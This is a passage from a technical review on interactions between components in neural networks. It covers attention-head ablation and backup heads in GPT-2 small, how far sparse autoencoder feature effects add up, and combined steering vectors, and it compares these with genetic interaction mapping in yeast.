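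L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but noising captures only 11% of it and ranks the head twelfth. Restoring L9H6, one of the three name movers, in the corrupted run raises the margin, but so does corrupting it in the clean run. Noising therefore ranks it 142nd out of 144, among the heads that seem to do harm. On any single prompt where the effect reverses like this, no order-preserving rescaling of the outcomes can remove the interaction.

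Denoising produces the opposite error. The corrupted sentence has no repeated name, so the repetition signal from L5H5, an induction head, has little to combine with, and the head appears to do almost nothing. The S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising. A researcher would need both experiments to find the whole circuit.

The averages also obscure wide variation across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than its average.

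### Removing heads in groups

Heads can interact with each other as well as with the paths that bypass them. When researchers corrupt several heads at once, the damage equals the sum of the heads' separate NIEs plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group among them. Measuring each head's PIE, NIE and INT individually does not reveal these terms.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the circuit's 26 heads, by replacing their activations with ones from the corrupted prompt, lowered the margin by 4.75 on average. Removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing all the heads did less damage than removing the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

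The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Removing them lowers the margin by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been removed, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. With damage counted as positive, the interaction between these heads and the circuit is −2.52.

Some of the interactions reflect the order in which the heads act. The S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, so removing a head from one stage should reduce what a head in the other contributes. All 36 pairs with one head from each stage have a negative interaction, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This resembles the masking in the Labrador's coat.

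The year task is an example of the opposite sign. GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" partly with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the components that alternate with attention in each layer. Ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates how much they matter.

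### Duplicate genes and backup heads

Geneticists have long known that disabling a gene often has no obvious effect. Under good laboratory conditions, a yeast cell can survive the loss of any one of roughly four in five of its genes. One reason is that genomes contain duplicate genes, which arise when a stretch of DNA gets copied and may keep overlapping functions. Another is that a cell can have two different pathways that produce the same result.

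Geneticists call a pair of genes synthetic lethal if losing either one is harmless but losing both kills the cell. Oncologists exploit this with drugs that block the protein PARP. Cells that have lost *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* rely more heavily on other ways of repairing their DNA, and PARP-blocking drugs interfere with that repair. The drugs can therefore kill a tumour that has no working copy of the affected gene while sparing the patient's other cells, which still have one.

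The backup name movers are the counterpart in GPT-2 small, and single ablations can miss them for the same reason. Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of a network compensates for the loss of a part. Gong, Lu and colleagues describe a method for finding the parts responsible in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). They start with a simple example of the difficulty:

output = q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after its removal, and b does the same for the backup. In the intact model, the output is 1 with or without the backup, and its gradient with respect to b is zero. No score that relies only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can therefore distinguish the backup from a component that does nothing at all. Once the primary component is removed, the output equals b, so the backup's effect is easy to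 detect.

Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the model's predictions change. They then ablate the three name movers together and, with those three still ablated, ablate each candidate again. They rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown. The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of its interactions with the name movers, including the three-way and four-way ones, so they don't need to measure each interaction separately.

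Gong and colleagues also measured how the heads' effects on the margin combine. Unlike Vaidyanathan and colleagues, they ablated heads by setting their activations to zero. With no heads ablated, the margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

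The effects within each group are nearly additive. Almost all the interaction is between the groups, at 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the total damage. This is a milder version of synthetic lethality, since the model loses only half its margin. A random set of the same size was roughly additive, which suggests that interactions are concentrated among heads with related functions. But random sets would rarely include an unusual pair, so this does not rule out interactions elsewhere.

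The ranking placed a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Its top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, worse than chance, so the result depended on removing the name movers in particular.

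### Backups or counterweights?

Self-repair has at least three explanations, which can all be partly right. One is that a transformer rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so removing a large contribution increases the effect of everything left in the stream. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling at its original values, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains only a small part of it.

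Another explanation is that the backup heads respond by contributing more. Removing the name movers raised the eight backups' combined direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues froze the backups' outputs at their original values to prevent this response, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

The third explanation is that components which normally oppose the answer stop doing so. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that researchers have mistaken this opposition for a repair mechanism, and that the opposing heads are already coupled to the name movers in the intact model. The paper tests this with a law relating the response to the size of the intervention. In the indirect-object circuit, all seven heads that obeyed the law were opposing heads.

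Gong and colleagues' own figures lend this some support:

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

Heads outside the documented backup group supplied slightly more than half of the compensation. These heads include the two negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers changes the effect of one negative name mover, L10H7, from −1.25 to +0.27. L10H7 suppresses whatever name the model is about to output, so it has nothing to suppress once that name loses its support.

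Backups and counterweights can also operate at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten information-retrieving heads from the language model Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup response grew, while the heads that suppress copying, as negative name movers do, gradually weakened until almost none of their suppression was left by the tenth removal.

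Cells also have both backups and counterweights. A duplicate gene can substitute for a lost one, and a feedback loop that holds a process back weakens when the process slows down. Someone mapping a circuit may not see a dormant backup until the primary part is removed, but a counterweight has a visible effect in the intact model. For example, L10H7 has the most negative effect of any head under both noising and denoising.

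Even the eight documented backups are a mixed group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each one's effect grew after they removed the name movers, and two heads accounted for about 80% of the total growth. L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Three others, which behave most like name movers, changed by no more than 0.02, so they look more like additional name movers than backups.

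### Redundancy in other circuits

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so the evidence elsewhere is less direct. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight other models, and then ten more heads that their method had selected. In every model, removing these ten did more damage to copying than removing ten random heads. But a gradient-based method applied only to the intact model did about as well, averaging 6.9 times the damage of random heads compared with 6.7 for Gong and colleagues' method. Conditional ablation clearly helps to find the name movers' backups, but it is less certain that it generally finds parts that simpler methods miss.

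Induction heads in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern of redundancy. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the model copies a random sequence it has already seen once. Ablating the five known induction heads destroyed 60.8% of this ability. Wang also used the model's weights to group its heads into communities, based on how strongly each head's output aligns with the inputs of later heads. Ablating the whole 30-head community that contains the induction heads destroyed 94.7% of the copying ability, while ablating matched sets of random heads typically destroyed 1.9%.

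The other 25 heads have almost no effect individually, and Wang concludes that they contain redundant machinery. However, they would need to contribute only about 1.4 percentage points each to make up the difference, so small additive effects could explain some of it.

### Two rows of weights that matter only together

Parts much smaller than heads also interact. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that removing either of two weight rows in DNABERT-2 did almost no harm, but removing both did, with an interaction of 2.0118. When they halved the weights in both rows instead, the interaction fell to 0.0528.

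If the interaction were proportional to the product of the amounts removed, halving both amounts would leave a quarter of it, or about 0.50. The measured value is roughly a tenth of that, so most of the interaction appears only as the removal nears completion. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation is strong enough to push a network into nonlinear failure. Their result shows that two apparently useless rows can be jointly essential, but it is weaker evidence of how much the rows depend on each other when the model is working normally.

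The backup heads, by contrast, respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the backups' average effect on the margin rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, with no threshold at which they switched on.

Tzanakakis and colleagues tested whether the pair in DNABERT-2 was an isolated case by suppressing ten unusually active rows, including these two, in many combinations. They then tried to predict the damage from held-out combinations. With the rows at half strength, adding up the separately measured effects was no better than guessing the average every time. An additive model fitted to other combinations explained 52% of the variance, and adding terms for all 45 pairs raised this to 89%. With the rows fully removed, the pairwise terms raised it from 58% to 79%. Pairwise interactions therefore matter in this group even under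 mild suppression, although a fitted additive model can capture a good part of their effect, as it does in genetics.

We can know that two parts interact without knowing whether their combined effect is smaller or larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the SmolLM2-1.7B pair described earlier, the damage almost completely cancelled. When Tzanakakis and colleagues paired each of those rows with a third row from the same layer, one pair did somewhat less damage than the sum and the other did somewhat more.

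In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) looked for a rule that would predict the sign of the interaction between two components. Khemais located components involved in the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using five versions of the sentence with different names, and found a measurable interaction in three of them. In one of the three, removing either component lowered the score, but removing both lowered it by less than the sum of the separate effects. In the other two, the sign matched what a simple rule based on the separate effects would predict. Khemais argues that no simple rule is likely to work in general, because the interaction depends on how the first change travels through the layers between the components.

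### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against removing the interaction from the measurement and reporting only the pure effect, since denoising would drop most of the heads that detect the repeated name. They argue that INT is informative and should be reported as a finding. They follow epidemiology, where an interaction can be the most important result. One study they cite found that drinking alcohol raised the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lowered it in older ones, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

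In the indirect-object circuit, the signs of PIE and INT sort many of the heads by role. A positive PIE with a negative INT is typical of name movers and of the backups that resemble them. A PIE near zero with a positive INT marks heads that have an effect only in combination with other components, and a negative PIE with a positive INT marks the negative name movers. Researchers who already use noising need only one more run per component to get this information, whereas the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of components.

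This is a good argument for reporting INT, but the sorting worked partly because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified what the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the signs would be hard to interpret in a model whose functions are spread across many components. They also write that measuring INT is "not an escape hatch from combinatorial search".

INT also combines a component's interactions with all other components into one number. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Removing an S-inhibition head weakens the effect of both on the margin. The signs differ because induction heads raise the margin and negative name movers lower it.

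More seriously, a component can interact strongly with particular parts of a model and still have an INT of zero. When the name movers were removed, L11H2 responded more than any other documented backup, with an interaction of +0.596, but its INT was +0.002. A small INT therefore does not show that a component acts alone, though a large one is a reason to test the component in combination with others.

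## How far the effects of dictionary features add up

SAE features look more promising than attention heads as units whose effects add up. Training selects the features to add up to the model's activations, while heads are part of the transformer's design and were not chosen to have additive effects. Even so, the features' effects on the model's behaviour may not add up.

### Adding activations and adding effects

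An SAE's decoder, which sums the features' contributions, is linear. Removing two features therefore changes the reconstruction by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, so their interaction in the reconstruction is zero.

The rest of the model then computes its output from the activation h. If that computation were linear over the relevant range,

behaviour = c + w · h

then removing a feature would have the same effect whichever other features were present. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that effects on behaviour would then add exactly. But the later layers of a language model are not linear, so the decoder's additivity guarantees nothing about behaviour.

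Features can interact wherever several of them feed the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how common this sharing is in a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. (A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once.) On average, the feature with the largest input to a neuron supplied only 30% of the total input, counting positive and negative inputs alike. Even when features share a neuron, their contributions still add if their combined input stays on a straight stretch of the neuron's response curve.

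### Keeping and removing random subsets

Ma and colleagues measured how much of this reaches the output. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token position. They kept a random subset, subtracted the contributions of the others among the 16 from the activation, and ran the rest of the model. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the model's original behaviour.

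A set of 16 features has 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues tried 384 of them per prompt, keeping each feature with probability one half. They fitted two models to 256 of the subsets and tested both on the other 128. The additive model has a constant and one number for each feature, and the pairwise model adds a number for each of the 120 pairs.

Their main measure is the SAE additivity residual:

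SAR₁ = (variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained) / (total variance of the behaviour across subsets)

SAR₂ is the same quantity for the best pairwise model. The reported values were measured on the test subsets, so they also include some error from fitting the models to a limited sample.

SAR₁ can be small even when an interaction is fairly large. Suppose there are only two features, each kept half the time, as variants are in a yeast cross. The model's score is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 3 with both. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, a third of the joint effect. The best additive model gives each feature an effect of 1.5 and predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75, so each prediction is off by 0.25. The squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the score is 1.1875, which makes SAR₁ only 5.3%. With the same sampling, even the pure interaction y = x₁x₂ has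 a SAR₁ of just 33%.

### Small residuals in late layers

Ma and colleagues ran the main comparison on three models and six behaviours, with 1,000 prompts for each combination. The table gives the median SAR₁.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
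| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The scores are logits or differences between logits, so the choice of scale probably does not explain these residuals. Ma and colleagues tested 57 settings, including other layers and four smaller models, and the median SAR₁ was above zero in every one. When they replaced the behaviour with a linear function of the activation, the residual fell to zero within rounding error, as it should if the method does not create interactions itself.

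An additive model does well in these late layers. A SAR₁ of 5% means that its typical error is about 22% of the behaviour's standard deviation, since errors scale with the square root of the variance. The model still puts most subsets in the right order. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores averaged 0.978. Including pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

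The additive model is less reliable at predicting whether an edit will raise or lower the score. Averaged over the 18 combinations, it predicted the wrong direction of change from the original behaviour for 9.0% of the subsets, compared with 5.1% for the pairwise model. The subset it predicted would score highest fell short of the best score by an average of 2.7% of the available range, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model.

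A model with 120 extra parameters might do better just because it is more flexible. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples and kept the single effects. The pairwise model ranked the subsets better than the model with triples in all 18 combinations. In Mistral-7B, it also removed 79% of the residual for copying, 83% for recalling facts and 76% for identifying the indirect object. Most of what the single effects miss in that model is therefore pairwise, much as pairs accounted for most of the remaining variance in many of Park and colleagues' protein datasets.

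An SAE's reconstruction error is a poor predictor of whether its features' effects will add. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Across prompts, the correlation with the rate of wrong directions was between 0.27 and 0.43 for SAR₁, depending on the behaviour, and between −0.11 and −0.01 for reconstruction error. The dictionary that reconstructs best may therefore not be the one that best predicts the effects of combined edits.

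### Features against random mixtures

The same activations can show more or less interaction depending on the directions researchers use to describe them, as the two descriptions of y = uv showed. The small residuals may therefore not be specific to SAE features. Any 16 directions in the same region of activation space might give residuals that are just as small.

To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, using rotations that kept the total contribution the same, so the full set still reproduced the original activation. They drew eight rotations for each of 100 prompts and again kept and removed subsets.

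The SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations, typically by a factor of about two. The largest gaps were in Mistral-7B, where the residual for subject-verb agreement was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures. In the same model, however, the two were nearly tied on the number-comparison task, at 6.5% and 6.6%.

This is good evidence that SAEs find directions with somewhat separate effects on the rest of the model, even though SAE training rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, so the result does not show that SAE features are the most additive description available. Features from a different dictionary of the same activations could be more or less additive.

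### Earlier layers and larger sets

The residuals are considerably larger in earlier layers. The next table gives the median SAR₁ for copying at the earliest and latest layers that Ma and colleagues tested in each model.

| Model | Layers | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 and 10 | 29.8% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 1 and 5 | 13.7% | 0.07% |
| Gemma-3 270M | 5 and 15 | 17.4% | 0.7% |
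| Gemma-3 1B | 7 and 22 | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 and 29 | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 and 24 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 and 27 | 20.0% | 25.6% |

In early layers, the residual ranged from 11% to 32% across all the behaviours and models tested. It generally declined in later layers, where an edit passes through less nonlinear computation before it reaches the output. Random mixtures usually showed the same decline, so at least part of it comes from having less computation left and not from better features. The decline was not steady in Llama-3.1 8B, where the residual for copying was 4.5% at layer 21 but rose again by layer 27.

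The low figures for late layers therefore apply to the easiest part of the problem. An explanation of how a model reaches an answer has to include the early layers, where a third of the variance can be impossible to explain as a sum of single effects. Including pairwise effects also helps less there. In Mistral-7B, they removed 34% of the residual for the indirect object at layer 8, compared with 76% at layer 24.

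SAR₁ also rose with the number of features. In Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 to 20 features raised it from 4.6% to 8.7% for comparing numbers, from 5.5% to 6.9% for the indirect object and from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying. These increases are modest, but an explanation of a longer answer might involve hundreds of features at many positions and layers. Nobody can extrapolate safely from 16 features at one position to a set like that.

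Choosing the most prominent features can also introduce artefacts of the dictionary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models whose activations vary mostly along a single direction, which in extreme cases accounts for 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can rebuild this direction from several features that each point partly elsewhere, as long as the unwanted parts cancel. For example, one feature might contribute +5 in an irrelevant direction and another −5. Removing the first leaves the −5, which can damage the model's output.

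This interaction between features comes from how the SAE divided up the activation, which varies between training runs. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 randomly chosen features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the models that had shown the problem.

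It is unclear how far this affects the SAR figures, because Delisle and Tan ranked features by the damage from removing them, while Ma and colleagues ranked them by activation. Delisle and Tan also found that the dominant direction barely distorts the reconstruction scores of the Llama dictionaries that Ma and colleagues used, but distorts those of the Gemma-3 dictionaries by a factor of about two.

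### Pairs of neurons

A similar test on individual neurons found small interactions within a layer and larger ones between layers. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for neurons that affect whether a model begins its answer with a refusal. They measured this tendency as the average logit of words such as "Sorry" minus the average logit of words such as "Sure". They removed the 15 highest-ranked neurons one at a time and in all 105 pairs, then divided the size of each pair's interaction by the size of its joint effect.

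In Qwen3-4B, the interaction averaged about 2% of the joint effect for pairs with a measurable single effect. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was 6% for neurons in the same layer and 26% for neurons in different layers. This difference makes sense because neurons in the same layer receive the same input, so removing one cannot change another's activity, while removing an earlier neuron can change the input to a later one. In two other models, the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test could not show whether they added up.

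Liu and colleagues also measured interactions for 184 neuron pairs in Llama-3.2 3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The two neurons in each pair came from different layers. For each of 16 prompts, they summed the interactions and compared the total with the part of the effect that single neurons did not explain. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18. They conclude that the interactions are "noisy rather than coherent", which supports ranking neurons by their separate effects.

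That conclusion is reasonable as a first approximation, but 16 prompts are too few to establish it. A measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Interactions that vary from prompt to prompt can also matter a lot on a particular prompt, even if they average out. Because the neurons ranked highly on their own, the test would probably have missed a pair like the two weight rows in DNABERT-2, which matter only together.

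### Adding sixteen directions

Steering usually adds features the model had not activated, or had activated only weakly. Ma and colleagues tested steering with 16 features of Llama-3.1 8B that other researchers had selected because their activity correlated with correct answers. Each feature belongs to a different layer, from layer 12 to layer 30, and has a fixed steering strength. They added 1,024 combinations of these features while the model answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 subjects. They scored each combination by the share of questions the model answered correctly.

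| | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 64% | 39% |
| Rank correlation with measured accuracy | 0.587 | 0.779 |

The additive model did far worse here than when active features were removed, and even the pairwise model left more than a third of the variance unexplained. The individual effects of these directions are therefore a poor basis for choosing a combination of them.

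Results varied by subject. The additive model left only 22% of the variance unexplained for engineering, but 92% for chemistry, which the pairwise model reduced to 57%. In 5 of the 14 subjects, the pairwise model predicted new combinations slightly or considerably worse than the additive one. For law, it left 93% of the variance unexplained, compared with 77% for the additive model. Each subject had only 100 questions, and the pairwise model, with 137 adjustable parameters, can easily fit noise. The additive model's overall figure of 64% is also rough, since a smaller sample of combinations gave 78%.

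Two differences from the first experiment could have increased the residual. The steering features are spread over 16 layers, so each one changes the activations that later ones are added to. The experiment also used accuracy as the score, which can show interactions even when contributions to the logits add perfectly. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the test at one layer with a logit as the score, so it is unknown how much of the 64% would remain.

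Studies of other steering methods report similar difficulties. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that adding two steering vectors at once reduced the expression of the intended traits by at least 15% under every method tested, and that one trait often dominated the other. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that larger steering vectors can dominate the sum, and that the sum's size and direction become harder to control as more vectors are added.

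These problems can arise without interactions. If a vector for brevity also makes a model less polite, combining it with a vector for politeness will weaken the politeness even if all the effects add. Researchers can distinguish such side effects from interactions by measuring each vector's separate effect on both traits and comparing the sums with the joint result.

### Removing is not the reverse of adding

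If a model responded linearly, doubling an active feature and setting it to zero would have equal and opposite effects, because the two edits move the activation equally far in opposite directions. Jack Lindsey tested this in an April 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, using an SAE on a small four-layer transformer to edit features that were active in a passage. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in Lindsey's test, setting a feature to zero harmed the model's performance significantly more than doubling it.

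Giglemiani and colleagues' own experiments suggest one reason why a response might be uneven. They pushed an early-layer activation in GPT-2 further and further in one direction and recorded the change in the final layer. When they started from an activation the model had produced, the final layer changed little at first and then sharply. Earlier researchers had called the flat region an activation plateau and suggested that it helps the model ignore small errors.

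Plateaus would produce interactions in the same way as the instrument that registered nothing below 3. Two added directions might each have almost no effect alone, but together push the activation past the edge of the plateau.

Combinations of features that the model would not normally produce may also behave differently. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations by replacing every active feature with another that is active about equally often. The plateaus around these activations were less pronounced than those around real ones. Choosing replacements with similar angles between them reduced the difference but did not remove it. Real activations therefore have a structure that a list of features and their strengths does not capture.

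Removing features is not always safer than adding them. Removing a random half of the 16 most active features also creates combinations that the model would rarely produce, and Lindsey found that removal was the more damaging edit. The size of an edit may matter more than whether it adds or removes features. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. Weak steering should therefore be easier to predict than strong steering, as it was with Guo and colleagues' gradients.

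### Changing the dictionary

Researchers can also train a dictionary to have fewer interactions between its features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a training penalty on several features feeding the same neuron. The penalty doubled the average share of a neuron's input that comes from its largest contributing feature, from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92% but increased the reconstruction error by 25%.

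The team then kept only the largest feature at each neuron. With a moderate penalty, the layer retained 63% of the performance that the full set of features gave, compared with 10% without a penalty. Automatic labels were about as accurate with a strong penalty as with none. So some of the overlap between features is avoidable, at least in a very small model. The method covers only MLP neurons and ignores interactions that arise in attention or normalisation.

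Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, take the opposite approach and build interactions into the decoder. Their example is the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give Starbucks its own feature, which hides any connection to stars and coffee, or it can add a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature, which gives the same result as a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE adds terms for products of features:

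reconstruction = constant + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Here aᵢ is the direction for a single feature, bᵢⱼ for a pair and cᵢⱼₖ for a triple. There are far too many pairs and triples to learn a separate direction for each, so PolySAE builds the pair and triple directions from a small shared set. For GPT-2 small, adding them this way makes the SAE only about 3% larger.

When Koromilas and colleagues used a single feature to classify texts, for example by topic or language, PolySAE features scored about 8% higher on average than those of ordinary SAEs. The strength of a pair's interaction term was almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the terms probably don't just reflect which words tend to appear in the same texts.

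The number of meaningful terms is harder to estimate. Koromilas and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether pairs of features produced the combined concept that their labels suggested. Of the 70,000 pairs it scored, 12% (more than 8,000) received above 0.9 out of 1 and so appear meaningful, but most of the scored pairs have no clear interpretation.

They also tried steering GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts. For instance, steering with PolySAE's features for Canada and oil made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", whereas an ordinary SAE's features led to "Trans Mountain". PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. This test added only the two single-feature directions and left out the interaction term. It therefore shows that PolySAE learned more useful single directions, but does not test whether the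 interaction terms can steer a model.

PolySAE's product terms describe how features combine to form an activation, whereas SAR₁ measures what later layers do with that activation. Koromilas and colleagues found that the product terms lowered reconstruction error in only 3 of 12 comparisons. An ordinary SAE can represent a combination by giving it a feature of its own. If a behaviour depends on two features only through their product, a third feature that is active when both are present would make that behaviour additive. This requires a longer dictionary, because every combination that matters needs its own entry.

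## Searching for interactions among millions of candidates

Researchers must find an interaction before they can include it in an explanation, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A set of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples and 2ⁿ subsets of all sizes.

### Counting the combinations

Ten million genetic variants form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs. The standard GWAS threshold of one in 20 million comes from dividing a 5% error rate by a million tests. Dividing by the number of pairs instead gives a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵.

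The stricter threshold only a little more than doubles the number of people a study needs. A result must lie about 5.5 standard errors from zero to pass the ordinary threshold and about 8.0 to pass the stricter one, and the required sample grows with the square of this number. In Zuk and colleagues' example, finding the interaction took about 90 times as many people as finding the variants, so most of the difficulty came from the interaction's weak signal.

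A neural network gives the same output every time it processes the same prompt with the same edit, apart from rounding. Measuring an interaction on one prompt therefore requires no significance threshold, and the main constraint is computing time. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off a set of attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B and scoring the model on 120 questions took about 1.7 seconds on one processor. The last column shows how long testing every pair would take at that speed.

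| Parts | Pairs | Triples | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 active features | 120 | 560 | 3.4 minutes |
| The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B | 523,776 | 178 million | 10 days |
| A million features | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 27,000 years |

With 10,000 processors, the million-feature search would take just under three years for pairs but about 900,000 years for triples.

Most of those tests would be pointless on any one prompt, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Testing all 65,536 subsets of Ma and colleagues' 16 active features would take about 31 hours at the same speed. But a whole prompt has far more than 16 active features. If 50 are active at each of 100 positions in each of 30 layers, there are 150,000 active features and 11 billion pairs.

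Some pairs of features are also hard to observe because they rarely activate together. If 50 features out of a million are active at each position in a text, the average feature is active at one position in 20,000. Two such features, if independent, would both be active at one position in 400 million. Researchers could search a great deal of text without seeing the pair, much as geneticists rarely find a person with two particular rare variants.

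### Every pair of genes in yeast

Yeast has only about 6,000 genes, which form 18 million pairs, so geneticists have been able to test most of them. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, built more than 23 million double mutants. They used automated equipment to cross strains that lacked one gene with arrays of strains that each lacked another. Roughly 1,000 genes are essential, meaning the cell dies without them, so for these the team used temperature-sensitive mutations and grew the cells at a temperature that slowed their growth without killing them.

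The method assumes that independent effects on growth multiply. If f is a mutant's growth relative to a normal cell, the interaction is

ε = f_AB − f_A·f_B

If one mutation reduces growth to 0.8 of its normal level and another to 0.5, the double mutant should grow at 0.4 under the multiplicative rule. Adding the separate losses would predict 0.3, so researchers who used the additive rule on the same colonies would get a different list of interactions.

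Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions, where the double mutant grew worse than expected, and 350,000 positive ones, where it grew better. Together these make up only about 4% of the double mutants, but they are still far too many for anyone to study individually. The average gene had about 100 negative and 65 positive interactions, and essential genes had roughly five times as many as the others.

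To make sense of the interactions, the team compared the genes' profiles, meaning the full list of each gene's interactions with other genes. Genes whose profiles had a correlation above 0.4 usually belonged to the same pathway or protein complex. Correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 joined these clusters into broader processes such as DNA repair, and weaker ones grouped the processes by cell compartment, such as the nucleus.

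This sorts genes into pathways but does not show what each gene does there or in what order the genes act. For example, an essential gene of unknown function, which the team named *IPA1*, had a profile like those of genes that process the ends of RNA messages. Test-tube experiments then showed that *IPA1* mutants cut and finished RNA poorly, and sequencing confirmed widespread errors in the cells' messages.

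They also found six poorly understood genes with similar profiles. These genes interacted strongly with genes that move proteins around the cell and genes that make certain amino acids, so the team suspected from the map that the six genes help deliver amino acid transporters. Ordinary cell biology experiments then supported this mechanism. Microscope images showed that one transporter was in the wrong place in the mutants, which also took up less of the amino acid phenylalanine.

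Growth is also a crude measurement. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* recommends measuring the activity of many genes instead, and describes an experiment that did so in yeast strains with one or two deletions. In the most common kind of interaction, different sets of genes responded to the same double deletion in different ways. A growth score would have combined these responses into one number, as a logit difference reduces a network's output to one number.

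### Triples of genes, and human cells

Yeast has 36 billion possible triples of genes. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, tested 195,666 of them, or about one in 184,000. They chose 182 pairs of genes and combined each pair with about 1,200 other mutations. To isolate the three-way interaction, they subtracted what the single mutants and the pairs predicted:

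τ = f_ABC − f_A·f_B·f_C − ε_AB·f_C − ε_AC·f_B − ε_BC·f_A

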